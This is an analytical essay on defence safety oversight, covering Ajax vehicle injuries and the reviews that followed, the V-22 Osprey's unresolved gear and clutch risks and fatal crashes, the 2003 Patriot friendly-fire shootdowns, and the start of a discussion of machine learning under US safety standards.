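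Just over a week after the announcement, Ajax crews began Exercise Titan Storm on Salisbury Plain. The army stopped the exercise on 22 November, after eight days. Thirty-five soldiers from 23 vehicles had reported symptoms, and some were vomiting or shaking. Some had reportedly spent 10 to 15 hours in the vehicles. Portal Obronny's *Ajax nie był bezpieczny?* reports that doctors later attributed two soldiers' symptoms to something other than Ajax, which probably explains why several later accounts give the number as 33. Pollard suspended training with Ajax, and in December he stopped trials as well after vibration hurt another soldier.

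In January 2026 a ministerial review found that officials had not reported safety problems to a high enough level. The papers sent to ministers described Ajax as safe but did not convey the combined weight of earlier injuries and other problems. *‘Angry is an understatement’* (Markson, 2026) reported that Pollard withdrew the declaration of initial operating capability and that the senior responsible owner left the post. The national armaments director took over supervision of the programme, although he was one of the five people Pollard had asked for reassurance.

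The army's safety investigators found no single technical cause. They described a combination of faults and conditions, including wrongly tensioned tracks, loose or missing bolts, cold, poor air quality inside the vehicles and differences in crew training. In April, Pollard (2026) told Parliament that measured exposure to noise and vibration had been below the legal limits.

The ministry and MPs disagreed about what this meant. Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly of DE&S told the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee in March that Ajax had no inherent fault if crews operated and maintained it correctly. According to Ward in *Army blames soldiers’ ‘user error’ after Ajax crews left vomiting and shaking*, she suggested that crews might have to check the tracks at every stop. She did not accuse them of ignoring instructions, since track tension changes on a long cross-country drive.

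Dartford reported in June, in *MPs question if Army’s £6.3 billion Ajax armoured vehicle will ever be*, that the committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, had called the advice "an insult to intelligence". The committee doubted that soldiers could make such checks during long periods of combat. This is the better argument because a safety case covers a stated use in a stated setting, and the setting for an armoured scout vehicle includes long drives by tired crews who may not be able to stop.

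All the soldiers from Titan Storm had returned to normal duties by June, according to *Ajax the show must go on* in the army's magazine, Soldier. A third review of the programme followed on 30 November 2026. Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's infrastructure and projects body, found that the vehicles had been well short of the quality needed for operations when ministers declared them ready. He described the programme's safety culture as "outdated and immature", according to LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*. Many of the failings were ones Sheldon had already described, even though the programme's leaders were all new. Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers, and blamed optimism and poor communication, among other things.

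The government decided to keep Ajax and, on the same day, added £2.2 billion to the programme's budget, taking the total above £8 billion. Most of the new money pays for maintenance and support that Pollard said the ministry had always planned, so the increase is not all for fixing the vehicle. If trials succeed, some of it would pay for an automatic track tensioner, which would replace an instruction that tired crews have to follow.

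### Too little reach, or someone else's job

One explanation for what happened in 2020 is that the independent regulator had too little power inside the programme. The Ministry of Defence review judged the land regulator's oversight "not adequate" and well below the standard in the air and at sea. It recommended giving the regulator the resources to certify land equipment, with the Military Aviation Authority as the model. A regulator that had to certify Ajax before trials could have demanded measured noise levels and would have given the trials unit's commanding officer an ally with technical authority.

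The withdrawn report of May 2020 complicates this. The regulator learned of serious concerns in time, from people who had taken a risk to report them, but then dropped the matter. More legal power would not have helped unless its staff also had the evidence and confidence to use it. QinetiQ, which was also supposed to be independent, failed in a similar way in its part of the Nimrod safety case.

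Another explanation is that separating safety from delivery encouraged programme staff to treat safety as someone else's job. The senior responsible owner and the programme team managed the risk of missing delivery targets, while the duty holders managed the risk to trials crews. DE&S, the army and a joint safety panel each tracked different risks. The review found that this arrangement made it harder for people to report and escalate safety risks, and it recommended that one forum, chaired by the senior responsible owner, consider all of them. Sheldon's account of staff who left concerns to the duty holder chain supports this explanation.

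Responsibility for safety on Ajax was divided mostly between parts of the delivery organisation. DE&S was responsible both for delivering the vehicles and for advising the army that they were safe to test. The army wanted the vehicles and also held the risk to its soldiers. None of them was independent of the schedule, so dividing responsibility caused confusion without adding much protection. SUBSAFE also divides responsibility, but it brings the separate offices together before a submarine sails, and any of them can stop it from sailing.

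The first explanation fits the start of the trials better. In March 2020 the important people inside DE&S and the trials unit already knew the calculator might be wrong, but no one outside the programme could insist on measurements. The second explains more of what happened that autumn, when injury reports did not reach the director of capability and a regiment trained on vehicles that doctors, scientists and trials crews had all questioned.

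Neither explanation fits the events of 2025 as closely. Exposure to noise and vibration was below the legal limits, so Ajax might have passed a certification test for both. A regulator would therefore have needed to inspect how well the factory built the vehicles and how crews maintained them in the field. Officials also could not say that safety was someone else's responsibility, because the minister had asked them about it directly. Putting the senior responsible owner in charge of safety would not have given much protection either, since he was among those who gave the reassurance.

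*Lessons from the Ajax Programme*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, points to lost expertise as a further explanation. Both government and industry had lost expertise after more than 15 years of armoured vehicle projects that the army and the ministry failed to carry through, which leaves officials more dependent on companies' claims. The history of the calculator supports this, as the army closed its working group on noise and vibration in 2018, the same year DE&S began telling Ajax crews to rely on General Dynamics' figures.

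The ministry has accepted Simcock's findings and mostly describes the problem as one of culture. Pollard promised to encourage "candour over reassurance" and commissioned work on the conditions that had weakened challenge inside the department. Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, the commander of land forces, said the army had not listened well enough to its soldiers. Simcock made no formal recommendations but presented Ajax as a warning to other programmes.

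By the end of November 2026, limited training had resumed. General Dynamics was reporting to Pollard's office every 30 days on the quality of its work, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). Pollard said what the army did next with the vehicles would depend on evidence rather than "artificial timelines".

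## The V-22 Osprey: accident risks accepted and left open

Under the US rules, a senior official must accept a serious accident risk before a programme exposes anyone to it, but accepting the risk does not provide money to fix it. On the V-22 Osprey, a transport aircraft that three US services fly, known risks have stayed open for a decade or more. Four Osprey crashes between March 2022 and November 2023 killed 20 people, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025). At least two of these crashes involved a kind of failure that engineers had known about for years.

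### Clutches and gears

The Osprey is a tiltrotor, which takes off vertically like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane (Congressional Research Service, *V-22 Osprey Aircraft*, 2025). In June 2025 the Marine Corps had 348 Ospreys, the Air Force 52 and the Navy 29. A Joint Program Office inside the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) manages the aircraft for all three services.

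Each engine drives a large rotor, called a proprotor, through a gearbox that slows the rotation. Shafts link the two sides so that one engine can drive both proprotors if the other fails.

In a hard clutch engagement, the clutch between an engine and its proprotor slips and then suddenly grips again, violently straining the drive system. This happened to a Marine Corps Osprey over a gunnery range in California in June 2022. According to Janes, the strain sheared a shaft in the system linking the engines, the right proprotor lost thrust, and the aircraft went into a turning descent from which it could not recover. All five Marines aboard died.

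The gears have a different problem. Their steel sometimes contains inclusions, tiny impurities where a crack can start. Inclusions are often left over from melting, and many are too small for inspectors to detect. They occur at random, so a programme that makes enough gears can expect some eventually.

### The crash off Japan

On 29 November 2023 an Air Force Osprey was flying towards Okinawa for an exercise when the crew received a warning about the left proprotor gearbox. A magnetic detector had caught a metal chip in the oil and was burning it off with an electric current. Such chips can be harmless debris or a sign that a gear is breaking up.

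The Air Current's *Flawed metal & failed communication* (2024) reconstructs what followed. A second warning came 23 seconds later and a third 12 minutes after that. After the third, the flight manual advised landing "as soon as practical", which left the timing to the pilot. He continued towards Okinawa, 300 nautical miles away over open water. A more serious warning followed the fifth, and the advice changed to landing "as soon as possible". The crew turned towards the island of Yakushima, 15 minutes away, although three closer islands had a usable runway or helipads.

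While waiting for other traffic, the crew received a message that the chip detector had failed. Metal flakes had overloaded it, but the pilot thought the fault was minor and was relieved. The gearbox failed on the final approach, 49 minutes after the first warning. The aircraft rolled over twice and hit the sea, killing all eight people aboard.

A small gear called a pinion had cracked, and a piece of it had jammed the gearbox and stripped the teeth from another gear. Investigators suspected that an inclusion, an impurity in the metal, had caused the crack, but they could not confirm it because later damage had obscured the evidence. The aircraft's sensors had begun recording vibrations five minutes before the first warning, but the crew could not see the data because it could only be downloaded to a ground station after the flight.

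The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* named the gearbox failure and the pilot's decisions as causes, and poor risk management and crew coordination as contributing factors. Unusually, the lead investigator, Michael Conley, also blamed the programme office. In a passage quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he wrote that the programme had given safety assessments "insufficient treatment" and communicated them inadequately, which limited the services' chances to take their own precautions.

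### What the programme office knew

The Air Current found that NAVAIR and Bell, which is responsible for the drive system, had known about inclusions in the gear steel since 2011. The first in-flight gear failure that engineers attributed to an inclusion occurred in 2013. At least ten such failures preceded the crash off Japan. The ten known failures all produced chips and cockpit warnings, and the aircraft landed safely.

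Bell's engineers formally assessed the danger in 2014 and 2020. They estimated how often inclusions would crack a critical gear, then how often the gearbox would fail before the pilot could land. Nobody could predict how long a damaged gearbox would keep running, so in 2014 the engineers assumed the pilot would get a warning and land safely half the time. Depending on the assumptions, their estimates ranged from about one catastrophic failure per 10 million flight hours to more than one per million. In 2020 they also considered flights over water, where a crew may have nowhere to land. For Navy Ospreys, which they expected to spend about 80 percent of their time over water, the estimate rose to nearly eight per million hours.

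The programme classed the risk, at more than one per million flight hours, as catastrophic in severity and remote in probability, which makes it "serious" under the safety standard. The same risk could be rated "high" if it were measured over an aircraft's whole life instead of per flight hour.

A serious risk needs the users' agreement as well as a senior official's acceptance. The programme's principal for safety confirmed to Air Force investigators that assessments in 2012, 2014 and 2020 had identified serious risks. The official did not know of anyone having completed acceptance of the 2014 and 2020 risks with the Air Force, and said, "Those risks were not processed." Newsday reported that NAVAIR's later review traced the defect to 2006 and found that the office did not formally assess or accept the risk until March 2024, four months after the crash.

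The ratings also depended on an assumption by Bell's engineers that pilots would land promptly after a chip warning, but the flight manual did not require crews to react immediately to the first or second warning. One officer in charge of aircrew standards told investigators that they had not expected chips to lead to a lost rotor so quickly.

Since the crash, Air Force crews have had to land as soon as practical after the first warning and as soon as possible after the second. Under that rule, the crew that crashed off Japan would have had to head for the nearest safe landing place more than 48 minutes before the gearbox failed.

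### How often Ospreys have accidents

Two official reviews of the Osprey came out on 12 December 2025. One was *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO analysed accident data up to fiscal year 2024 and interviewed people at seven Osprey units. The Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) had ordered the other review in September 2023, two months before the crash off Japan. That review concentrated on the previous three to four years.

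GAO defined a serious accident as one involving death, permanent disability, extensive hospitalisation, a destroyed aircraft or at least $600,000 in damage. The rates below come from Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, GAO's testimony to Congress on its findings:

| Service | Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2015–2022 | 2023–2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps | 8.58 | 13.93 | 62% |
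| Air Force | 50.58 | 88.74 | 75% |

The Navy, which began operating its version in 2021, had no serious accidents. The increases are based on only 18 accidents in two years, so they may be partly due to chance.

The Air Force's Osprey had the highest serious accident rate of 37 aircraft types in five of the nine years GAO compared. The Marine Corps version was among the worst ten of 21 types in nine years out of ten, but this is weaker evidence of a high accident rate because the worst ten include nearly half the types.

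The measure also counts accidents without injuries. In November 2024, an impurity in the metal broke a gear in another Air Force Osprey and caused about $2.8 million in damage but hurt nobody, according to Air Force Special Operations Command's *AFSOC releases CV-22B Accident Investigation Board report*. Military Times (2025) agrees with the aircraft's defenders that the Marine Corps version has a lower mishap rate than the fleet average, so the result depends on which accidents and years are compared.

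Better gears would prevent only some of these accidents. Of the 242 causes reported for serious accidents, GAO classified 138 as human error during operations and 73 as part failures.

### The list of open risks

The Joint Program Office had identified 79 safety risk assessments since 2010, and GAO found that 34 were unresolved in June 2025. Six of those covered general dangers such as bird strikes, which officials had accepted for the life of the programme. The other 28 had been unresolved for a median of about nine years, and 17 of them for six to 14 years.

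NAVAIR's reviewers also reached a figure of 28, but they were counting unresolved risks with potentially catastrophic results. They classed 12 as serious and 16 as medium, according to The Air Current. Among the Navy's aircraft, only the F-35 had more unresolved catastrophic risks, and only two of the F-35's risks were serious. The Osprey's risks had been open for more than ten years on average, compared with six for other naval aircraft.

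Some unresolved assessments cover risks that the programme has reduced and accepted, such as damage to the cabin in a crash. But six of the 12 serious risks had already occurred, in 74 events in flight, three of them catastrophic. Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025) adds that seven of the 12 worst accidents in four years involved failures of parts already in the risk database.

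The list also had gaps. Osprey units told the programme office that overstretched maintenance staff and inexperienced crews were among their top safety concerns. The office ruled these out of scope because the services, not the programme, manage people and training. As a result, nobody analysed the concerns as risks or planned a response.

### How separate risks add up

Officials accept accident risks one hazard at a time, although crews are exposed to all of them together. If each of the Osprey's 12 serious risks had the lowest probability its rating allows, one catastrophic failure per million flight hours, together they would cause 12 per million hours, or one every 83,000 hours. At that rate, the Marine Corps fleet alone, which has flown more than 686,500 hours, would have had about eight catastrophic failures. NAVAIR counted three across all the services, so some ratings are probably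 too cautious or apply to only part of the fleet.

A programme manager could accept each of the 16 medium risks without a more senior signature. If each had a probability of one in 10 million per flight hour, their combined probability would be 1.6 in a million. A single hazard with that probability would be a serious risk.

Adding the probabilities would not necessarily raise the rating, because the standard's "remote" level covers a thousandfold range. Twelve failures per million hours is still "remote", so the 12 serious risks together would get the same rating as any one of them. An official would need a separate limit for the whole aircraft to see the difference.

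NAVAIR enforces airworthiness standards strictly when it first certifies an aircraft, but its reviewers found that it did not regularly return to those standards to check how much risk had accumulated in service. They concluded that the Osprey's total risk had been growing since it entered service. The safety standard requires programmes to manage hazards throughout a system's life, but the Osprey's programme office often kept risks on its list without working to close them.

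### Temporary measures

The lasting fixes for both drive system problems are still years away:

| Problem | When known | Temporary measures | Lasting fix due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard clutch engagement | First seen in 2010 | Time limit on the input quill assembly, the part joining the gearbox to the engine, from February 2023 | Redesigned assembly across the fleet by 2034 |
| Inclusions in gears | Known by 2011 | Stricter landing rules and limits on distance from a landing site, from March 2024 | Gears of cleaner steel across the fleet by 2033 |

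Temporary measures can work well. The programme office told Defense One (2023) that its measures, including replacement of the input quill assembly, had cut hard clutch engagements by more than 99 percent. But this reduction came roughly 13 years after the first hard clutch engagement. In the meantime, the programme had redesigned the clutch, run tests and updated procedures without fully understanding how the assembly failed.

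The flight limits have reduced the aircraft's usefulness to the services. When Ospreys returned to the air in March 2024 after a three-month grounding, Air Force crews had to stay within 30 minutes of a landing place. NAVAIR's commander expected the restrictions to last until at least mid-2025, and Breaking Defense (2025) later put the date at 2026.

Officials told GAO that the delays occurred because the engineering was difficult, funding priorities shifted, and the offices that controlled the money did not always agree to pay for safety work. They also said that three services with different missions and fleet sizes had to coordinate changes and release aircraft for them. NAVAIR's reviewers also blamed a lack of urgency. Earlier reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had recommended improvements but set up no way to track whether anyone made them.

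### The services' case and the work of 2026

NAVAIR's main explanation is that the Osprey is the first and only military tiltrotor and the most mechanically complex aircraft in service. NAVAIR (2025) said its review had reaffirmed that the aircraft was airworthy under established controls.

The V-22 Joint Program Office's *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026) reports that the programme has eliminated 29 catastrophic risks since 2006, downgraded five serious ones and completed 176 safety-related hardware changes, with another 56 in progress. However, NAVAIR's reviewers found almost as many catastrophic risks still unresolved as the office says it has eliminated.

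The new gears are made of steel melted three times instead of twice. The programme office had planned to start fielding them in summer 2025 but moved the date to January 2026. By August 2026 the Marine Corps was testing the redesigned input quill assembly and expected to fit improved gearboxes across its fleet by January 2033, according to Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades*.

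A December 2024 assessment seen by The Air Current estimated that the new steel would prevent 85 percent of inclusion-related failures but still leave more than one catastrophic failure per million flight hours. If catastrophic failures fall by the same proportion, the rate with the old steel must be at least about seven per million.

Technicians were also installing vibration monitors by December 2025. Bell's engineers had noted in 2014 that better monitoring might catch a slowly growing crack. Shephard's *V-22 Osprey safety upgrade moves towards wider fleet installation* reports a $35.5 million order for 73 more sets.

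In September 2023, NAVAIR began seeking users' agreement for medium risks that could have catastrophic results, which goes beyond the department-wide rule. NAVAIR's review made 32 recommendations, including annual reviews of every open risk, annual briefings for the people who fly the aircraft, and a mid-life upgrade. The upgrade had no completion date as of December 2025.

### Tracking risks without controlling the budget

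The Osprey's separate safety process found the gear problem and rated it serious nearly a decade before the crash off Japan. But the people tracking the risk could not order new gears or sensors unless the services' budget offices agreed to pay for them. A fix for a rare failure competes poorly for funding if managers rank fixes by expected return.

An official asked to accept such a risk finds it hard to refuse. The Marine Corps relies on the Osprey for 75 percent of its rotary-wing assault transport, according to ExecutiveGov's *Marine Corps Completes MV-22B Osprey Program of Record*, and much of that work would go undone if the aircraft were grounded. Accepting the risk keeps the Osprey flying but removes the most immediate reason to pay for a fix.

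Money is only part of the explanation, however. In 2014 Bell's engineers could not identify a concrete way to eliminate the inclusions, and a larger budget might not have produced one quickly. The stricter landing rule, which might have saved the crew off Japan, cost very little. The programme office needed only to tell the services what its engineers had assumed about pilots. Poor communication and the lack of risk acceptance therefore seem to explain the crash better than funding does, while funding probably explains more of the wait for vibration monitors and new parts.

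If the acceptance of a risk expired unless the fix had funding and a completion date, the people who control the budget would face more pressure. Forbes had already advised time limits on acceptance in 2014. Since 2024, NAVAIR and the programme office have moved partway towards this, with action plans that give a responsible person, an estimated completion date and a source of funds. GAO found that these changes concentrated on Navy and Marine Corps Ospreys and did not include information on the Air Force's efforts. It made five recommendations, including a clear oversight structure for resolving known risks across all three services. The Department of Defense agreed to all five, but GAO still listed every one as open in July 2026.

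## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003: accident risk in automated software

The Osprey's programme office was slow to act on the aircraft's cracking gears, but its engineers had at least rated them as a safety risk. The US Army also knew that the software in its Patriot air defence system sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles, but it mostly left the problem to later software upgrades or to training. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

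### How Patriot decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station. Its software classifies each object the radar tracks, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

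John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are more likely, so when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

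In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched Patriot to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war. It kept using the automatic mode and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

In 2003 Patriot's assigned role was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no role against aircraft, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

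### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, gives this sequence:

1. The pilot began to descend. The descent matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's screen showed one coming straight at the crew.
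2. The battery sent the signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself. A working identification friend or foe (IFF) system replies automatically in code, but no reply came.
3. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds.
4. They fired, as the rules of engagement allowed. The missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly.

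The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was thought to have. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, a failure that did not always trigger a cockpit warning. The battery could not check a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

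The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft because its path was changing. But the Army trained Patriot crews to shoot early and trust the system.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Pilots were worried too. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy, in his last email home, named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns.

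On 2 April White was flying back to his aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile. The air defence command centre agreed, and seconds later another battery reported it too. Each report made operators at the other sites more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which describes US Central Command's findings.

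According to Hawley, there was no missile, only a false track caused by radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found White's aircraft instead. According to Central Command's summary, however, operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch.

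If Hawley is right, the standby precaution taken after the first shootdown contributed to the second. Standby was a procedure, the kind of fix the US safety standard ranks last, and it relied on people remembering under pressure that "ready" now meant "fire". Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement.

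The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, responded by forbidding them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order more or less took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### What the inquiries found and the tests had shown

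Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed the rules and were not negligent. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria and misleading instructions for aircrew. Its published recommendations deal mainly with the Tornado's IFF and the planning of airspace, which Britain could change. For Patriot, it could only send the Americans its report and ask liaison officers to follow up.

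The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But the board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air defence systems shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a war with nine missiles and 41,000 coalition flights.

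Tests had also revealed a separate fault, the misclassification of aircraft. Hawley found that Patriot's software had misclassified targets in a series of operational tests before the war. In an exercise in March 2000, Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the Army did not teach crews about it. Hawley gives several reasons. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, and the crews' success in 1991 had persuaded users that the software would not confuse aircraft with missiles. People who knew about the errors assumed that operators would catch them, but nobody tested this. When operators performed badly in tests, officials usually called it a training problem to be fixed later, and most of these problems were never fixed.

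### Performance, operator error or hazard

Suppose a test report says that Patriot's software took a friendly aircraft for a missile and the crew approved the shot. Officials could file this in at least three ways:

| Label | What officials look at | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance shortfall | How often the software classifies targets correctly | The programme manager |
| Operator error | Whether the crew should have noticed | Training commands or, after an accident, a disciplinary authority |
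| Hazard | How likely a friendly aircraft is to be shot down, and how severe that would be | The official senior enough to accept the risk, with the users' agreement if it is serious or high |

Hawley explains that when hardware or software falls short on performance, the programme manager must produce a "get well" plan before the Army releases the equipment, and an independent evaluator tracks the plan. But someone still has to decide how accurately the system must classify targets. Narrower criteria for identifying a missile would protect friendly pilots but might let through a real missile that kills the Patriot crew. A manager judged mainly on interceptions has a reason to keep the criteria broad.

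If officials attribute an accident to operator error, no one may be effectively responsible for fixing the problem. The evaluator could tell the Army's training commands about a problem but judged that it had no authority to make them produce a plan. In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to correct the failings of 2003, and Hawley considered similar friendly-fire errors still too common. The request to release the software mostly ignored the human performance problems.

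The label also affects who gets blamed. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since Patriot crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The published British and Defense Science Board summaries do not mention a hazard rating. The shootdowns still count as mishaps, because the crews meant to destroy missiles, not friendly aircraft.

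Under the safety standard, the severity is catastrophic, but the probability again depends heavily on the denominator. The standard rates software mainly by how much control it has over a hazard, but its ordinary probability scale shows the difficulty:

- Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units were of friendly aircraft. At 18 percent, the probability is frequent and the risk high.
- Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which is remote, so the risk is serious.
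- The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two errors in, say, four million observations is improbable, so the risk is medium and the programme manager could accept it alone.

The requirement for users' agreement is also poorly suited to Patriot, because the user representative would come from the Army, but the aircrew Patriot shot down served in the Royal Air Force and the US Navy.

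Commanders can also treat misclassification as an operational risk and change the rules for firing. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. He said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that if Patriots could not tell an aircraft from a missile, they needed much tighter rules of engagement. Tightening the rules would have been quick and cheap, but commanders first had to know about the fault.

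Filing the fault as a hazard seems the best first step, because the programme does not have to decide in advance whether the fix lies in software, training or the rules for firing. The hazard record also stays open if the first fix fails. The programme should probably also treat the software error as a performance shortfall, since that is what produces a "get well" plan.

### Ding's explanation

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) blames accidents like these on the "waterfall" model of software development, in which a contractor fixes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the software in order. The people who will use it give most of their feedback near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. As a result, displays may be confusing, developers miss dangers that users would have noticed, and known faults stay in place because it is too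 late to correct them.

Ding compares this theory with two older ones. According to normal accidents theory, some accidents are unavoidable in systems with many interacting parts and little time to correct mistakes. According to the theory of high reliability organisations, experienced operators and a strong safety culture can prevent such accidents. Ding chose accidents that other writers had used to illustrate these theories, then looked for evidence that only his theory would predict, such as a known design fault that did not add complexity and that training could not have solved. He used declassified documents, an archive of expert discussions, and interviews with developers and officials.

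He has four cases:

- **USS Vincennes, 1988:** The cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported it descending. An engineer with combat experience had argued in the 1970s for a display of how fast altitude was changing, and lost.
- **Patriot, 2003:** The contractor, Raytheon, left most testing of whether operators could cope with the automation until the design was nearly complete.
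- **USS John S. McCain, 2017:** The destroyer hit a tanker and ten sailors died. The crew had become confused about which station controlled the steering and propellers. The Navy had not consulted its own human factors experts about the touch-screen controls, and crews surveyed afterwards overwhelmingly preferred mechanical ones.
- **The Kabul airlift, 2021:** Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that works closely with users, had built the planning tool for the flights. When the tool struggled with the load, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

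Ding accepts that complexity helps explain the F/A-18 shootdown, since several radars following one aircraft could produce false tracks that would have been hard to foresee. Complexity explains the Tornado shootdown less well, because testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. He also doubts that better crews would have made much difference, as they had little time or information to overrule the software.

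The British board's findings count against Ding on that last point. The board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and that a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise it as friendly. Unloaded codes and missing radios are not software design faults either. Ding also cites the Defense Science Board's puzzlement as evidence about Patriot's development, but the Defense Science Board was writing about an IFF system that many aircraft and weapons shared.

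Hawley is Ding's main source on Patriot, and he supports all three theories. He criticises the "irreversible waterfall", says Patriot units fall short of high reliability organisations, and calls the shootdowns "normal accidents". His history also complicates Ding's timeline. Hawley's early studies had supported the case against using automatic mode for conventional air threats, and the Army's first guidance ruled out that use. The Army reversed its position after a war, when the system was already in service.

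### Four cases and the problem of hindsight

Four cases, all American, cannot show how much the waterfall model raises the accident rate. The model was the usual way to develop US military software, so most accidents would involve software developed that way whether or not the model caused them. A fairer test would also include waterfall systems that worked safely and iterative ones that failed.

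Hindsight is also a problem, because an investigator who knows how an accident happened can usually find someone who warned about it. Ding has a partial answer, because government auditors gathered their evidence on weaknesses in Aegis testing before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, though they published it three weeks afterwards. Similarly, Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automated air defence, and an Army investigator later told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. But it is hard to know how many equally serious warnings about other systems were not followed by accidents.

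Even so, Ding makes a good case that accident inquiries begin their accounts too late. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed Aegis.

### Does faster development make software safer?

Ding recommends developing software in short cycles, with users involved from the start. His evidence comes mostly from the 17-day Kabul airlift, and he acknowledges that one mission proves little. The failure of the airlift's planning tool was also easy to notice, and engineers could test a repair before releasing it. Patriot's misclassifications, by contrast, were rare and might not be noticed until a missile had hit an aircraft.

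Frequent releases make rare errors harder to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that a new version shoots down fewer than one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, the Army would need about 60,000 flights without such a shootdown, far more than the coalition flew in the war. If it replaced the software before then, it would have to start counting again. The same problem applies to frequently updated AI models. A new version can also be worse in some respects. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, found that one later Patriot release performed better against some threats and worse against others.

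The standby order of 2003 was a quick response to experience in the field. Commanders issued it within 11 days of the first shootdown, and it may have helped cause the second.

The case for involving users early is much stronger than the case for releasing software often. Designers can have operators try prototypes and simulators, where a mistake would not kill anyone. Patriot's designers would also have needed to listen to pilots, who did not use the system but had noticed that its radars kept locking on to their aircraft.

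## Machine learning in weapons: how US and British safety rules apply

People wrote the criteria that caused Patriot to misidentify a Tornado aircraft as a missile, so investigators could read them afterwards and see that they were too broad. With machine learning, engineers do not write the criteria. They run the model on many examples while an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until most of its answers are right. An image recogniser may have millions of weights, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them which pictures it will get wrong. This is a problem for the US safety standard, which deals with software largely by requiring engineers to analyse it.

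### Why the standard drops probability for software

Engineers rate a hardware hazard by severity and probability. For a part that wears out, such as a fuel pump, they can estimate the probability from the records of similar parts. Software does not wear out, but a fault is present in every copy from the first day and causes problems whenever certain inputs arrive, which may be on every flight over one airfield and never over another. Most military software also serves only one kind of system, so engineers have no failure records from other systems to consult. In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense calls the failure probability of a software function "difficult at best" to determine.

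Testers can measure a machine learning model's error rate by showing it 10,000 labelled pictures and counting its mistakes. But that rate applies to those pictures, and it may change with the season or the camera. Even a reliable error rate may be too high. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, point out that 90 percent accuracy is fine for recommending shoes but not for telling a missile launcher from a church steeple.

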